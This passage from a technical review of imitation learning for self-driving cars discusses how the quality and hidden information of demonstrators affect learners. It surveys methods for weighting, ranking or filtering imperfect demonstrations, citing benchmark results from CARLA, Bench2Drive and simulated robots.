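Until recently, most researchers in the field assumed that they do. Nguyen and colleagues write that early progress in CARLA depended closely on the quality of the demonstrator, and the best-known evidence comes from Roach, a demonstrator trained by reinforcement learning. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, trained the same camera network with the same version of DAgger, once with an improved version of CARLA's autopilot as the demonstrator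 and once with Roach. They tested both in a new town, in new weather and busy traffic:

| | Autopilot | Its learner | Roach | Its learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 79 | 43 | 96 | 66 |
| Routes completed without collision or blockage | 91% | 31% | 95% | 57% |
| Red lights run per km | 1.9 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Vehicle collisions per km | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.4 |
| Times blocked per km | 0.2 | 19.4 | 0 | 2.8 |

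Changing the demonstrator raised the learner's driving score by 23 points. Part of this gain seems to reflect how well the demonstrators themselves drove. The autopilot often ran red lights because it waited too long at junctions and missed the green phase, and the learner trained on it ran even more.

The two learners differed most in how often they got stuck, and this difference has another cause. The autopilot's learner stopped for reflections in puddles, which this version of CARLA rendered wrongly. The autopilot itself doesn't use a camera and never reacted to puddles. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement with Roach to its more natural driving, which would make the difference a matter of the teacher's style more than its skill, but they didn't test this. Roach's learner also hit more vehicles per kilometre, though the figures vary a lot between runs, and the autopilot's learner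 had few chances to hit anything while it was stuck.

The same study shows how much the method of teaching matters. With Roach as the demonstrator throughout, the learner's score rose by another 22 points, to 88, when the learner also copied the probabilities Roach gave to different actions and the features inside Roach's network. Copying the features worked only if the learner received the navigation command as an input. The extra input closed a small imitation gap, because Roach's features contain the route and a learner without the command could not reproduce them.

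A second comparison, of learners trained on PDM-Lite with learners trained on Think2Drive, is weaker than it looks. On Bench2Drive, TransFuser++ scored 84.2 after copying PDM-Lite, while the best of six learners that had copied Think2Drive scored 64.2. Zimmerlin and colleagues think this is partly because PDM-Lite is the better driver. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) makes the same point in comparing its own learner, also trained on PDM-Lite, with the older learners.

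But the learners have different architectures, and that alone can produce differences of this size. The six that copied Think2Drive ranged from 18 to 64, a spread of 46 points with the demonstrator held fixed. The data differ in quality too. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* avoids the Think2Drive dataset because of known errors in its labels, which are no fault of Think2Drive's driving. And HiP-AD, which learned from a dataset other than PDM-Lite's, later scored 86.8 on Bench2Drive, more than TransFuser++ or SimLingo. (On the longer routes of Longest6 v2 it did much worse than either.)

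Bench2Drive sorts its routes by skill, and giving way to others was the only skill at which TransFuser++, which learned from PDM-Lite, did worse than the two best learners from Think2Drive. TransFuser++ succeeded on 40% of these routes and the other two on 50%, although PDM-Lite itself succeeded on 90%. The better demonstrator didn't help here, possibly because the learner couldn't see what was coming from behind.

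Settling the question would require training one network on both demonstrators, on the same routes and with correct labels, which none of these studies did.

Demonstrators that are neural networks can drive surprisingly badly. In *Coaching a Teachable Student*, Zhang, Huang and Ohn-Bar trained one on an overhead map with perfect information. It scored 26% on Longest6, an earlier version of the long-route benchmark, while the hand-written program it copied scored 72%. Adding the predicted movements of other road users to the map, and highlighting those the car was about to hit, raised the network's score to 73%. The camera-based learner trained with this improved demonstrator beat earlier ones by more than 20% in driving score. But the researchers had also redesigned the learner to match the demonstrator's internal features and softened the training targets in situations that were difficult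 for it, so the gain can't all be attributed to the better demonstrator.

The two views are compatible. A demonstrator that runs red lights teaches its learner to run them, and fixing this helps. But PDM-Lite loses only 3 points on Bench2Drive, while TransFuser++ lost another 13 when copying it. A demonstrator that is easier to copy could therefore improve the learner's score there much more than one that drives better. A more skilled demonstrator may still help on the 12 km routes, where PDM-Lite itself makes many mistakes.

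### Training the demonstrator and learner together

Nguyen and colleagues decided by hand what their demonstrator should ignore. If a demonstrator is a network that learns from a reward, training can automatically adjust the demonstrator to the learner.

Warrington and colleagues have the learner imitate the demonstrator, measure the learner's reward, and then change the demonstrator to increase it. On the frozen lake, the demonstrator came to walk round the lake, and the learner could follow it. Of the methods they tried, only this one reliably found the best policy for a walker who can't see the weak ice.

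Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, penalise the demonstrator for being hard to copy. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big],$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the demonstrator's choice of actions, $\pi_T$, differs from the learner's, $\pi_S$. The demonstrator therefore avoids situations in which the learner would act differently. Rendering a camera image for every moment would be slow, so a stand-in network predicts what the learner would do from the demonstrator's own data.

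The most interesting results are the new habits that the penalty produced. A simulated drone had to avoid pillars whose positions its demonstrator knew without looking. The demonstrator learned to face the direction of flight, which brought the pillars into the learner's camera view. A robot arm that had to open a drawer learned not to block the camera's view of the handle.

In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, the drone's learner succeeded in 46% of flights, compared with 5% for behaviour cloning and 8% for DAgger, although every demonstrator succeeded in more than 98%. A version without the penalty, in which the demonstrator and learner only shared the last layer of their networks, reached 38%, so most of the improvement didn't come from the penalty. Results varied by about 11 points between training runs.

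The penalty can also make the demonstrator worse at its task. Mammadov and colleagues compared this method with their own, RAIL, which restricts the demonstrator's input instead of its reward:

1. The demonstrator acts, and the system stores what both it and the learner would observe at each moment.
2. Two encoder networks turn these observations into a common code. Training makes the codes match if they come from the same moment and differ otherwise, so the code tends to keep only what both can observe.
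3. Reinforcement learning trains the demonstrator's policy on this code, without changing the encoders.
4. After training, the learner uses the same policy with its own encoder.

The table shows how often the learner succeeded in three of the four tasks. In "Corners", only the demonstrator knows which corner of a grid is the goal. In "TunnelVision", the learner sees obstacles only in the direction it faces. "CollectHealth" has more complex observations.

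| Task | Cloning | DAgger | Penalty on the demonstrator | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 24% | 38% | 37% | 100% |
| TunnelVision | 12% | 15% | 74% | 100% |
| CollectHealth | 28% | 84% | 49% | 98% |

The demonstrators used for the cloning and DAgger results succeeded 100% of the time in every task. With the penalty, the demonstrator's own success rate fell to 93–95%. When the researchers gave the learners the same information as the demonstrators, all the older methods did about as well as their demonstrators, which is good evidence that missing information caused the failures. Step 3 was essential, because when reinforcement learning could change the encoders, hidden information leaked into the code and the success rate in Corners fell back to 28%.

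DAgger did better than cloning in three tasks but worse in the fourth, a simulated running robot. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) also found it worse than cloning when a goal is hidden. In that case, the same movement by the learner gets labels that point towards different goals, whereas recordings of the demonstrator show it heading for one goal at a time.

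For the van, training a demonstrator with a reward has an advantage over editing a program, because a demonstrator that can't see the pedestrian but is still penalized for collisions can learn on its own to approach slowly. Slowing down adds 1.3 seconds at every van and prevents a collision at one van in ten, so it increases the expected reward if the penalty for a collision is larger than the penalty for 13 seconds of delay.

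These results come from grids, a drone, a robot arm and a running robot, not from ordinary driving. Reinforcement learning from the learner's own observations also solved Corners and TunnelVision every time, without any demonstrator. Nguyen and colleagues consider joint training impractical for large driving simulators because it usually needs a lot of compute-intensive simulation and a demonstrator that training can adjust. The best demonstrators in CARLA are hand-written programs.

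### Human demonstrators

Human drivers don't have privileged information, but what they perceive still differs from what a car's sensors record. A driver may slow down because someone honked, which a car without a microphone can't detect. The car's sensors also cover the driver's blind spots. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that learns from recordings made in clear weather and then drives in fog, copying the speed of drivers who could see far ahead.

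The first experiment isolated the effect in a maze. One demonstrator always knew where the goal was and went straight to it. A learner that could see only its immediate surroundings did badly after copying this demonstrator, because it never saw anyone search. A second demonstrator, with the same narrow view as the learner, had to search and was worse at the task than the first, but the learner did better by copying it and matched its performance.

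The driving experiments used about 150,000 scenes of human driving recorded by Waymo, each about nine seconds long. The researchers restricted what the learner could observe and compared plain cloning with cloning plus a penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. The table shows the share of test scenes in which the learner collided and the share in which it left the road.

| What the learner observes | Collision: cloning | Collision: with penalty | Off the road: cloning | Off the road: with penalty |
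|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Only what is within 6 m | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Only what is within 4 m | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| A 120° cone reaching 4 m | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Grislain and colleagues interpret the penalty's benefit as a sign of an imitation gap, but their results support this only weakly. A car that can see no farther than 4 m is nearly blind at normal speeds, yet with this limit the cloned driver collided in only 2 percentage points more of the scenes than when it observed everything recorded, and it left the road slightly less often. The penalty also helped when the learner observed everything recorded. They answer that even those recordings differ from what a person perceives, which is true, but covariate shift would produce the same pattern. The penalty applies while the learner is driving, so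 it gives practice in situations the recordings lack, whether or not the human driver knew something the learner didn't.

The clearest sign of a gap is that, with the penalty, the learner braked hard when another vehicle or the edge of the road came into its limited view. The human drivers had seen these earlier and braked gently, so the learner can't have copied the hard braking from them.

An experiment like the one in the maze would be more convincing. Nobody can modify a human driver the way Nguyen and colleagues modified PDM-Lite, but researchers could put people in a driving simulator and show them only what the learner's cameras record. Those people would probably drive more slowly past parked vans.

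## Separating good demonstrations from bad ones

An engineer who can't change how a demonstrator drives can still choose which of its recordings to use. Many methods for this keep behaviour cloning and change how much each recorded moment counts. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, write the general form as

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[-f(s,a)\,\ln \pi(a\mid s)\big],$$

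where $f(s,a)$ is the weight of action $a$ in situation $s$. Plain cloning gives every moment a weight of 1, and a filter gives rejected moments a weight of 0. Since behaviour alone can't separate a mistake from a preference, the weights have to come from somewhere else, such as a person's scores, a few trusted drives or an assumption about how demonstrators differ.

### Majority votes

The cheapest assumption is that most demonstrators are right most of the time. Suppose three drivers each choose the wrong lane 30% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if two or all three of them are:

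$$3\times 0.3^2\times 0.7+0.3^3=0.216 .$$

If three drivers each choose wrongly 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. With five such drivers, the rate falls to 16.3%. Copies of one script always make the same choice, so their majority is still wrong 30% of the time, however many copies there are.

Real demonstrators are probably somewhere in between. Say that three drivers share a bias, such as a preference for the right lane, that makes all of them wrong in the same 20% of situations, and that each errs independently in 12.5% of the rest. Each driver is again wrong 30% of the time, and the majority is wrong 23.4% of the time. That is almost as low as in the independent case, but adding drivers with the same bias can't push the figure below 20%, because they all vote for the same wrong action in the situations where the bias misleads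 them.

Behavioural cloning from noisy demonstrations, a method by Sasaki and Yamashina, needs only a single dataset. It trains a first clone on all the data, then retrains with each recorded action weighted by the probability the clone gives it. The script from the earlier example uses the right lane 80% of the time and the faster middle lane 20%, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. This raises the right lane's share to 0.64/0.68, or 94%, and a second round raises it to 98%. Like always taking the most probable action, the method exaggerates the demonstrator's main habit. In Xu and colleagues' tests, where most of the data were poor, it usually did worse than cloning everything with equal weights.

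Adversarial methods that estimate confidence without labels have a similar weakness. According to *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023), their estimates tend to increasingly favour poor demonstrations when these are the most common kind.

### Confidence labels

People can often judge a manoeuvre they couldn't perform themselves. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, use such judgements as confidence scores. For a recorded pair $x$ of situation and action, the score $r(x)$ is the probability that $x$ came from an optimal driver. If a share $\alpha$ of all the data is optimal, Bayes' rule gives

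$$p_{\text{opt}}(x)=\frac{r(x)\,p(x)}{\alpha},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the whole dataset. Weighting each moment by $r/\alpha$ therefore makes the dataset behave like one that contains only optimal driving. The average score serves as an estimate of $\alpha$.

Suppose a labeller scores the script's lane choices and gives 0.1 to the right lane and 0.9 to the middle one. Then $\alpha$ is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and the right lane's share drops from 80% to 0.08/0.26, or 31%. But a labeller who usually keeps right might give the right lane 0.9 and the middle lane 0.3. The right lane's share then rises to 92%, so the weighting strengthens the script's bias toward that lane.

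Scoring every moment would take too long. The first of two methods by Wu and colleagues, called 2IWIL, needs scores for only part of the data:

1. A person scores a small random sample of moments.
2. A classifier $g$ learns to tell good moments from bad ones. It minimises
$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{scored}}\big[r\,(\ell(g)-\ell(-g))+(1-\beta)\,\ell(-g)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{unscored}}\big[\beta\,\ell(-g)\big],$$
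with $\ell(z)=\ln(1+e^{-z})$. A scored moment counts as a good example with weight $r$ and as a bad one with weight $1-r$. The constant $\beta$, set to the unscored share of the data, lets the unscored moments help estimate the part of the loss that needs no scores.
3. The classifier supplies the missing scores, using $1/(1+e^{-g})$.
4. GAIL, the adversarial method described earlier, runs with weighted demonstrations:
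$$\min_\pi\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[\ln D]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}\Big[\frac{r}{\alpha}\ln(1-D)\Big].$$
Here $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a moment is the learner's.

Mistakes in step 2 carry over into step 4. The second method, IC-GAIL, avoids this by leaving out the classifier. It blends the learner's own moments with the bad part of the demonstrations, and trains the learner until the blend matches the whole dataset:

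$$\min_\pi\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}[\ln(1-D)]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[\ln D]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{scored}}[(1-r)\ln D].$$

Since the bad part is the same on both sides, the two can match only if the learner supplies the good part.

The experiments used simulated robots, not cars. One fully trained policy and two half-trained ones supplied equal amounts of data, and 20% of the data had scores. Both 2IWIL and IC-GAIL beat ordinary GAIL by a wide margin. IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy in four tasks, although it learned more slowly than 2IWIL.

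The scores came from a classifier trained in advance on the demonstrations rather than from a human labeller, so they were probably better than a person's would be. Adding random noise to them did little harm in the one task where the researchers tried it, but a labeller's consistent preference for the right lane would be harder to deal with. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) had no scores for its tests of these methods, so it derived them from the demonstrators' true reward, which a driving engineer wouldn't have.

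### A small trusted set

Someone can vouch for a few whole drives instead of scoring individual moments. Xu and colleagues' discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC) starts from a small trusted set $T$ and a large mixed set $M$, and trains two networks alternately.

The first is a classifier $d$, which should be near 1 for good driving and near 0 for bad. Simply training it to separate $T$ from $M$ would give every moment in $M$ a score of 0, including the good ones. The loss therefore has a third term:

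$$L_d=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_T[-\ln d]+\mathbb{E}_M[-\ln(1-d)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_T[-\ln(1-d)].$$

The constant $\eta$ is a guess at how much of $M$ is good. Good driving hidden in $M$ adds a penalty to the second term. The last term estimates that penalty from the trusted drives and subtracts it.

The second network is the policy, which minimises

$$L_\pi=\mathbb{E}_T\Big[-\ln\pi(a\mid s)\Big(c-\frac{\eta}{d(1-d)}\Big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_M\Big[-\ln\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{1}{1-d}\Big].$$

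The constant $c$ sets how much the trusted drives count. The method keeps $d$ between 0.1 and 0.9, which gives each moment in $M$ a weight between 1.1 and 10, so bad driving never drops out completely. If $M$ has ten bad moments for every good one, the bad ones have slightly more total weight, 11 against 10, even with a perfect classifier.

The classifier also receives $\ln\pi(a\mid s)$, the log of the probability that the current policy gives to the action. This helps if, for example, the trusted recordings show only the ends of drives, because the classifier would otherwise give good driving at the start a low score for being unfamiliar. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) objects that with this extra input, the classifier no longer reliably estimates the distribution of situations and actions it is supposed to compare.

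Xu and colleagues count DWBC as the best of six methods on 27 of 36 tasks with simulated robots and robot hands. In one task, the trusted set was a single good run, and the mixed set held nine more good runs among 1,000 random ones. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 100, DWBC scored 87, cloning the trusted run alone scored 24, and cloning the mixed set scored 2. Most of the wins came from tasks like this, where the good and bad data differed clearly. On the 12 tasks whose data came from a policy at many stages of training, DWBC was best on only about half. The quality of human driving also varies by degree, so those 12 tasks are probably the better guide to driving. The researchers also used the true reward to pick the trusted runs for those tasks.

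The evidence from driving is thin. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) included a parking task, where DWBC succeeded 98.0% of the time and cloning the trusted drives alone 96.4%. Both rates are so high that the task can't show much. A task in which a robot arm had to put a lid on a box was more useful. When only a third of the "trusted" data came from the expert, DWBC succeeded 35% of the time and plain cloning 50%. A badly chosen trusted set can thus make the weighting worse than no weighting, though on a second task the differences were mostly smaller and went both ways.

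A drive can also be good without resembling the trusted set. If the trusted drives all took place on dry roads, careful driving in the rain gets a low weight. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) raises this objection and instead weights an action by how much better it seems than what the current policy would do. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) adds that the classifier's boundary tends to become biased when the mixed set is far larger than the trusted one, as it usually is.

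Known bad drives can help separate good demonstrations from bad ones. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) describes a version of DWBC that adds a second classifier for undesirable demonstrations and bases its weights on the difference between the two classifiers' scores. An engineer who dislikes a lane habit could put examples of it in the bad set. With only a trusted set, whether the habit counts as good depends on how the trusted drivers behave. If they all keep right, moving to the middle lane looks like bad driving.

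### Ranked drives and extrapolation

Weighted cloning still copies recorded actions, so it has no systematic way to go beyond the best of them. (PlanT 2.0 scored slightly higher than its demonstrator on one benchmark, but nothing in the cloning loss favours such a result.) Brown and colleagues' T-REX, short for trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation, uses a different kind of information. A person ranks whole drives from worst to best, and a network learns a reward $r_\theta$ that agrees with the ranking. The loss is

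$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{\tau_i\prec\tau_j}\ln\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)}+e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}},\qquad R_\theta(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau}r_\theta(s),$$

where $\tau_i\prec\tau_j$ means that drive $j$ ranks above drive $i$. The loss falls as the better drive's total reward rises relative to the worse one's. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to collect as much of this reward as possible.

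Suppose three drives spent 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in the faster middle lane, and the person ranks the 30% drive best and the 10% drive worst because more time in that lane meant arriving sooner. Let the total reward of a drive be $w$ times its middle-lane share. With $w=0$, all three drives get the same reward and the loss is 2.08. With $w=10$, the loss is 0.75. Training on the ranking therefore makes $w$ positive, so the reward keeps rising with middle-lane share beyond the 30% in the data. The policy that collects the most reward stays in the middle lane 100% of the time, whereas cloning the best drive would have given 30%.

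The learned reward can also extrapolate too far. If the three drives averaged 30, 40 and 50 km/h and the fastest ranked highest, a reward that keeps rising with speed would fit the ranking perfectly. A policy trained on that reward might drive at 150 km/h, because none of the ranked drives was too fast. Adding a recklessly fast drive at the bottom of the ranking would help.

D-REX, a follow-up by the same group, makes the ranking automatically. It clones the demonstrator, lets the clone drive with increasing amounts of random noise, and assumes that more noise means worse driving. This is reasonable for crashes and weaving, which do increase with noise. But in the lane example, suppose the noise consists of sometimes picking one of the three lanes at random:

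| Share of random choices | Right lane | Middle lane | Left lane | Automatic rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% | Best |
| 50% | 57% | 27% | 17% | Middle |
| 100% | 33% | 33% | 33% | Worst |

The best-ranked drives are those with the most time in the right lane, so a reward based on lane choice will favour that lane. Reinforcement learning may then turn an 80% preference for the right lane into a 100% one. D-REX suits a demonstrator who has the right aim but pursues it clumsily, and it cannot detect when the aim itself is wrong.

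Brown and colleagues tested the two methods on Atari games and simulated robots. Pan and colleagues doubt that performance in more complex domains always falls steadily as noise increases. They also point out that both methods set the reward before the policy starts to learn. The policy may then reach situations unlike any in the ranked drives, where the reward can be badly wrong.

### Several demonstrators and a rule for unsafe driving

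Pooling several poor demonstrators without sorting them can greatly harm the learned driver's performance. *OIL* (Li, Müller and colleagues, 2018) used five simple steering and speed controllers as demonstrators in a driving simulator. Some were fast on straights but tended to crash in tight bends, and others were slow but precise.

| Demonstrations | Average distance from the centre line (simulator's units) | Time per lap |
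|---|---|---|
| Best controller, driving by itself | 19.5 | 84.5 |
| Cloning the best controller | 13.9 | 88.6 |
| Cloning all five | 388.6 | 112.7 |
| DAgger with the best controller | 38.6 | 88.3 |
| DAgger with all five | 25.9 | 87.8 |

Cloning all five gave an error 28 times as large as cloning the best one. With DAgger, adding the extra controllers reduced the error, so the damage depends on the training method as well as the demonstrators. Li and colleagues' method uses a task reward to pick the best controller. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) points out that there may be no demonstrator that is best in every situation, so the choice may have to change with the situation.

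*MEGA-DAgger* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adapts DAgger to learn from several imperfect demonstrators in simulated racing. A filter removes unsafe demonstrations before they join the dataset. When demonstrators give conflicting labels, the method compares the demonstrators on measures chosen for the scenario. The learner drove better than the demonstrators. Besides the demonstrations, the method needs a rule for what counts as unsafe and measures for settling conflicts, and those measures are close to a task reward.

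A safety rule can be very effective when one exists. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), a racing demonstrator lapped a simulated track in 5.171 seconds but broke the safety limits in 31 of 120 runs. A filter that tried 57 alternatives around each proposed action removed every violation and added less than 0.05 seconds per lap. This filter corrected actions during the drive, whereas MEGA-DAgger's filter removes recordings afterwards. Both depend on a rule that a computer can check.

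Filtering helps only if some of the demonstrations are good. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) reports that DAgger did badly in simulated racing because its scripted demonstrator just headed for the nearest waypoint. If every label comes from that rule, there are no better ones to keep. A filter that checks only for collisions and leaving the road would also miss demonstrations that stay in the right lane needlessly.

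### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Pan and colleagues' method, LEOS-IL, needs almost no labels as long as the demonstrators differ in skill. It treats each demonstrator $i$ as a mixture with a share $\alpha_i$ of good samples, and relies on good samples being more likely to come from skilled demonstrators. If two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data and have $\alpha$ values of 0.9 and 0.1, a good sample has a 90% chance of coming from the first demonstrator, and a bad sample has a 10% chance. A network that learns to predict who produced a sample therefore also learns something about the sample's quality.

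Let $f$ be the network's estimate that a sample is good. If all demonstrators supply the same amount of data, the probability that the sample came from demonstrator $i$ is, with the researchers' standard setting,

$$P(i\mid s,a)=\frac{\alpha_i f+(1-\alpha_i)(1-f)}{\sum_j\big[\alpha_j f+(1-\alpha_j)(1-f)\big]},$$

and the loss is the average of $-\ln P(i\mid s,a)$ for the true demonstrator. The skills $\alpha_i$ are unknown, so the method starts with random values, trains $f$, counts how many of each demonstrator's samples now look good, uses these shares as the new $\alpha_i$, and repeats.

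If all the $\alpha_i$ are equal, every demonstrator gets the same probability whatever $f$ is, so the loss contains no information about quality. The method restarts whenever its skill estimates are almost identical. Given three copies of one script, it would have to keep restarting or settle on a false difference in skill.

In a second stage, the learner acts in the simulator and receives $-\ln(1-f)$ as its reward, while further training corrects $f$. This matters most with weak demonstrators. In the test where only 5–15% of each demonstrator's samples were good, the second stage raised the share of correct picks from 43–79% to 88–99.9%. A simulated four-legged robot earned a reward of about 5,900, compared with 1,500 for cloning and 6,800 for the policy that had supplied the good samples.

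These results depend on knowing roughly how much of the data is good. The second stage keeps a fixed share of the samples as good, and the researchers set that share to the true value. When 10% of the samples were good and the method kept 20%, the robot's reward fell from about 5,900 to 1,800. Keeping only 5% did almost no harm, so underestimating the share is much safer than overestimating it.

The assumption that demonstrators differ only in how they mix one good policy with one bad one would also be harder to satisfy in driving. If one driver recorded data in Leeds and another in Lyon, a network could identify them from the buildings and treat the scenery as a sign of quality. A shared habit causes a different problem. If both skilled and unskilled drivers keep right, the method treats keeping right as part of the good policy.

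### Criticism in words

A single score can show that a moment is bad, but not what to do about it. Yang and colleagues (July 2026) replace scores with short descriptions of how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good, and how the movement should change. For a car stuck behind a lorry, a label might read "closing on a slower vehicle, staying here loses time, move left".

Hand-written rules first produce a label for every recorded moment. A small language model learns to predict the label from the situation and the action, and training then fixes its weights. The policy minimises

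$$\|a_E-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ C(\hat a)-C(a_E)\big),$$

where $a_E$ is the expert's action, $\hat a$ is the policy's, and $C(a)$ measures how unlikely the expert's label becomes if the action is $a$. The second term penalises an action that fits the expert's label less well than the expert's own action does.

In the parking task the method scored 96.8%, about the same as plain cloning. The clearest gains were in robot tasks, where scores rose from 55% to 80% for closing the box and from 34% to 47% for pushing two blocks into place. But a version with fixed categories instead of sentences reached 82% and 40% on those tasks, and parked successfully every time. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from splitting the judgement into parts, whether or not those parts are expressed in words.

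The quality of the rules matters a lot. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the labels for the box task, success stayed at 55%, about the same as with correct labels shuffled at random. Its labels matched the rules on 52% of the descriptions of progress and only 19% of the movement corrections. In this experiment, the useful knowledge came from whoever wrote the rules, though a newer model might do better.

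The same labels can be used simply to filter the data. For a robot that sweeps a block sideways, Yang and colleagues dropped the trusted set and kept only stretches in which several actions in a row satisfied the rules. Requiring ten such actions instead of two raised the share of real expert data from 23% to 84% and the success rate of plain cloning from 53% to 95%. The language method scored 88% on the stricter selection, so its added complexity was unnecessary when the data was clean enough.

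### Which method for which fault

| Imperfection | What can help | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Voting, averaging or D-REX | Errors that are independent, or noise that makes driving worse |
| Demonstrators of unequal skill | A trusted set, confidence labels or LEOS-IL | Good examples, good judges or a real difference in skill |
| Unsafe actions | A filter such as MEGA-DAgger's | A rule that a computer can check |
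| A bias that some demonstrators have | Labels, rankings or a trusted set from people without it | Someone who doesn't share the bias |
| A bias that all demonstrators have | Rankings or written criticism aimed at that habit | Someone who already knows the habit is wrong |
| Several harmless styles | Using one demonstrator, or a learner that can predict several paths | Knowing that the difference is harmless |
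| Information the learner lacks | None of these methods | – |

The last row follows from the example of the pedestrian behind a van. Both of the demonstrator's decisions in that example are right, so an honest labeller gives them the top score and the weights stay equal.

When all demonstrators share a bias, ranking has an advantage over weighting because it only needs drives that show the bias to different degrees. Weighting needs at least a few drives without the bias, since the learner can only copy behavior that was recorded. If the demonstrator is a program that can still be run, though, someone who has identified the bias can change the constant that causes it and record new drives, which is usually simpler than ranking or weighting.

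## Improving on the demonstrator with a reward

To improve on the recorded driving, the learner needs a measure of success so it can try its own actions and check whether they work better. The measure can be very rough. In one early method, an engineer only has to know which things are good and which are bad.

### Knowing only what is good

Abbeel and Ng's feature matching brings the learner's totals for speed, collisions and so on close to the demonstrator's. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), point out that this guarantee keeps the learner from doing much better than the demonstrator, as well as from doing much worse.

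They keep the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. But they also assume that the engineer knows the sign of each feature, so that more of it is never worse. "Speed" and "not in a collision" could be two such features. The weights $w$ are then zero or positive and add up to 1, and the learner looks for the policy $\psi$ that achieves

$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\ \min_{w}\ \big[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big].$$

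Here $\mu(\psi)$ and $\mu_E$ are the feature expectations of the learner and the demonstrator. The formula describes a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights under which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator. As in feature matching, the policy may be a random mixture of several policies.

The value $v^*$ can't be negative. By a theorem of von Neumann, it makes no difference which player goes first, so suppose the opponent does. The learner can then answer with the best policy for those weights, and the demonstrator can't beat that. With enough recordings and rounds of training, the learner's total reward $V$ satisfies, with high probability,

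$$V(\psi)\ \ge\ V(\pi_E)+v^*-\varepsilon ,$$

which sets no upper limit on how good the learner can be. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give all features equal weight.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the current weights.
3. Compare how much of each feature this policy and the demonstrator collect.
4. Shift weight away from the features on which the policy does well and towards those on which it lags.
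5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then mix all the policies in equal shares.

The script described earlier spends 80% of its time in the right lane and 20% in the faster middle lane. Let $m$ be the learner's share of time in the middle lane. If time in the faster lane is the only feature, the learner's advantage is $m-0.2$, so it always takes the middle lane and $v^*$ is 0.8. If a cautious engineer adds time in the right lane as a second feature to maximize, the learner's worst-case advantage is the smaller of $m-0.2$ and $0.2-m$. This is never above zero and reaches zero only at $m=0.2$, so the learner copies the script exactly.

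An engineer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. Syed and Schapire show that doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, so the learner goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

They tested the method in a simple three-lane driving game with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove at top speed and didn't care about collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

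| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game-based method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game-based method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game-based method, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The learner that watched the bad demonstrator got the same results as the learner without a demonstrator, so the bad demonstrations did no harm but don't seem to have helped either. The fast demonstrator did do harm, because its learner still had a collision every two seconds, while the learner without a demonstrator had none. The method is designed to do at least as well as the demonstrator on every good feature, and matching a car at top speed requires driving at top speed. A bad habit can therefore survive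 if it scores well on one of the features.

### The demonstrator's cost-to-go

If a simulator can score each decision, the learner can find out how much a mistake matters. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, object that DAgger treats all disagreements with the demonstrator as equally bad. In their example, a car is driving beside a cliff. Once it goes over the edge, the demonstrator steers straight ahead, which is easy to copy, so a learner that drives off the cliff can have a low imitation error.

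Their method, AggreVaTe, replaces the demonstrator's action with its cost-to-go $Q^*(s,a)$. This is the total cost to expect if the car takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and the demonstrator drives from then on. Each round has five steps:

1. Let the learner drive until a random moment.
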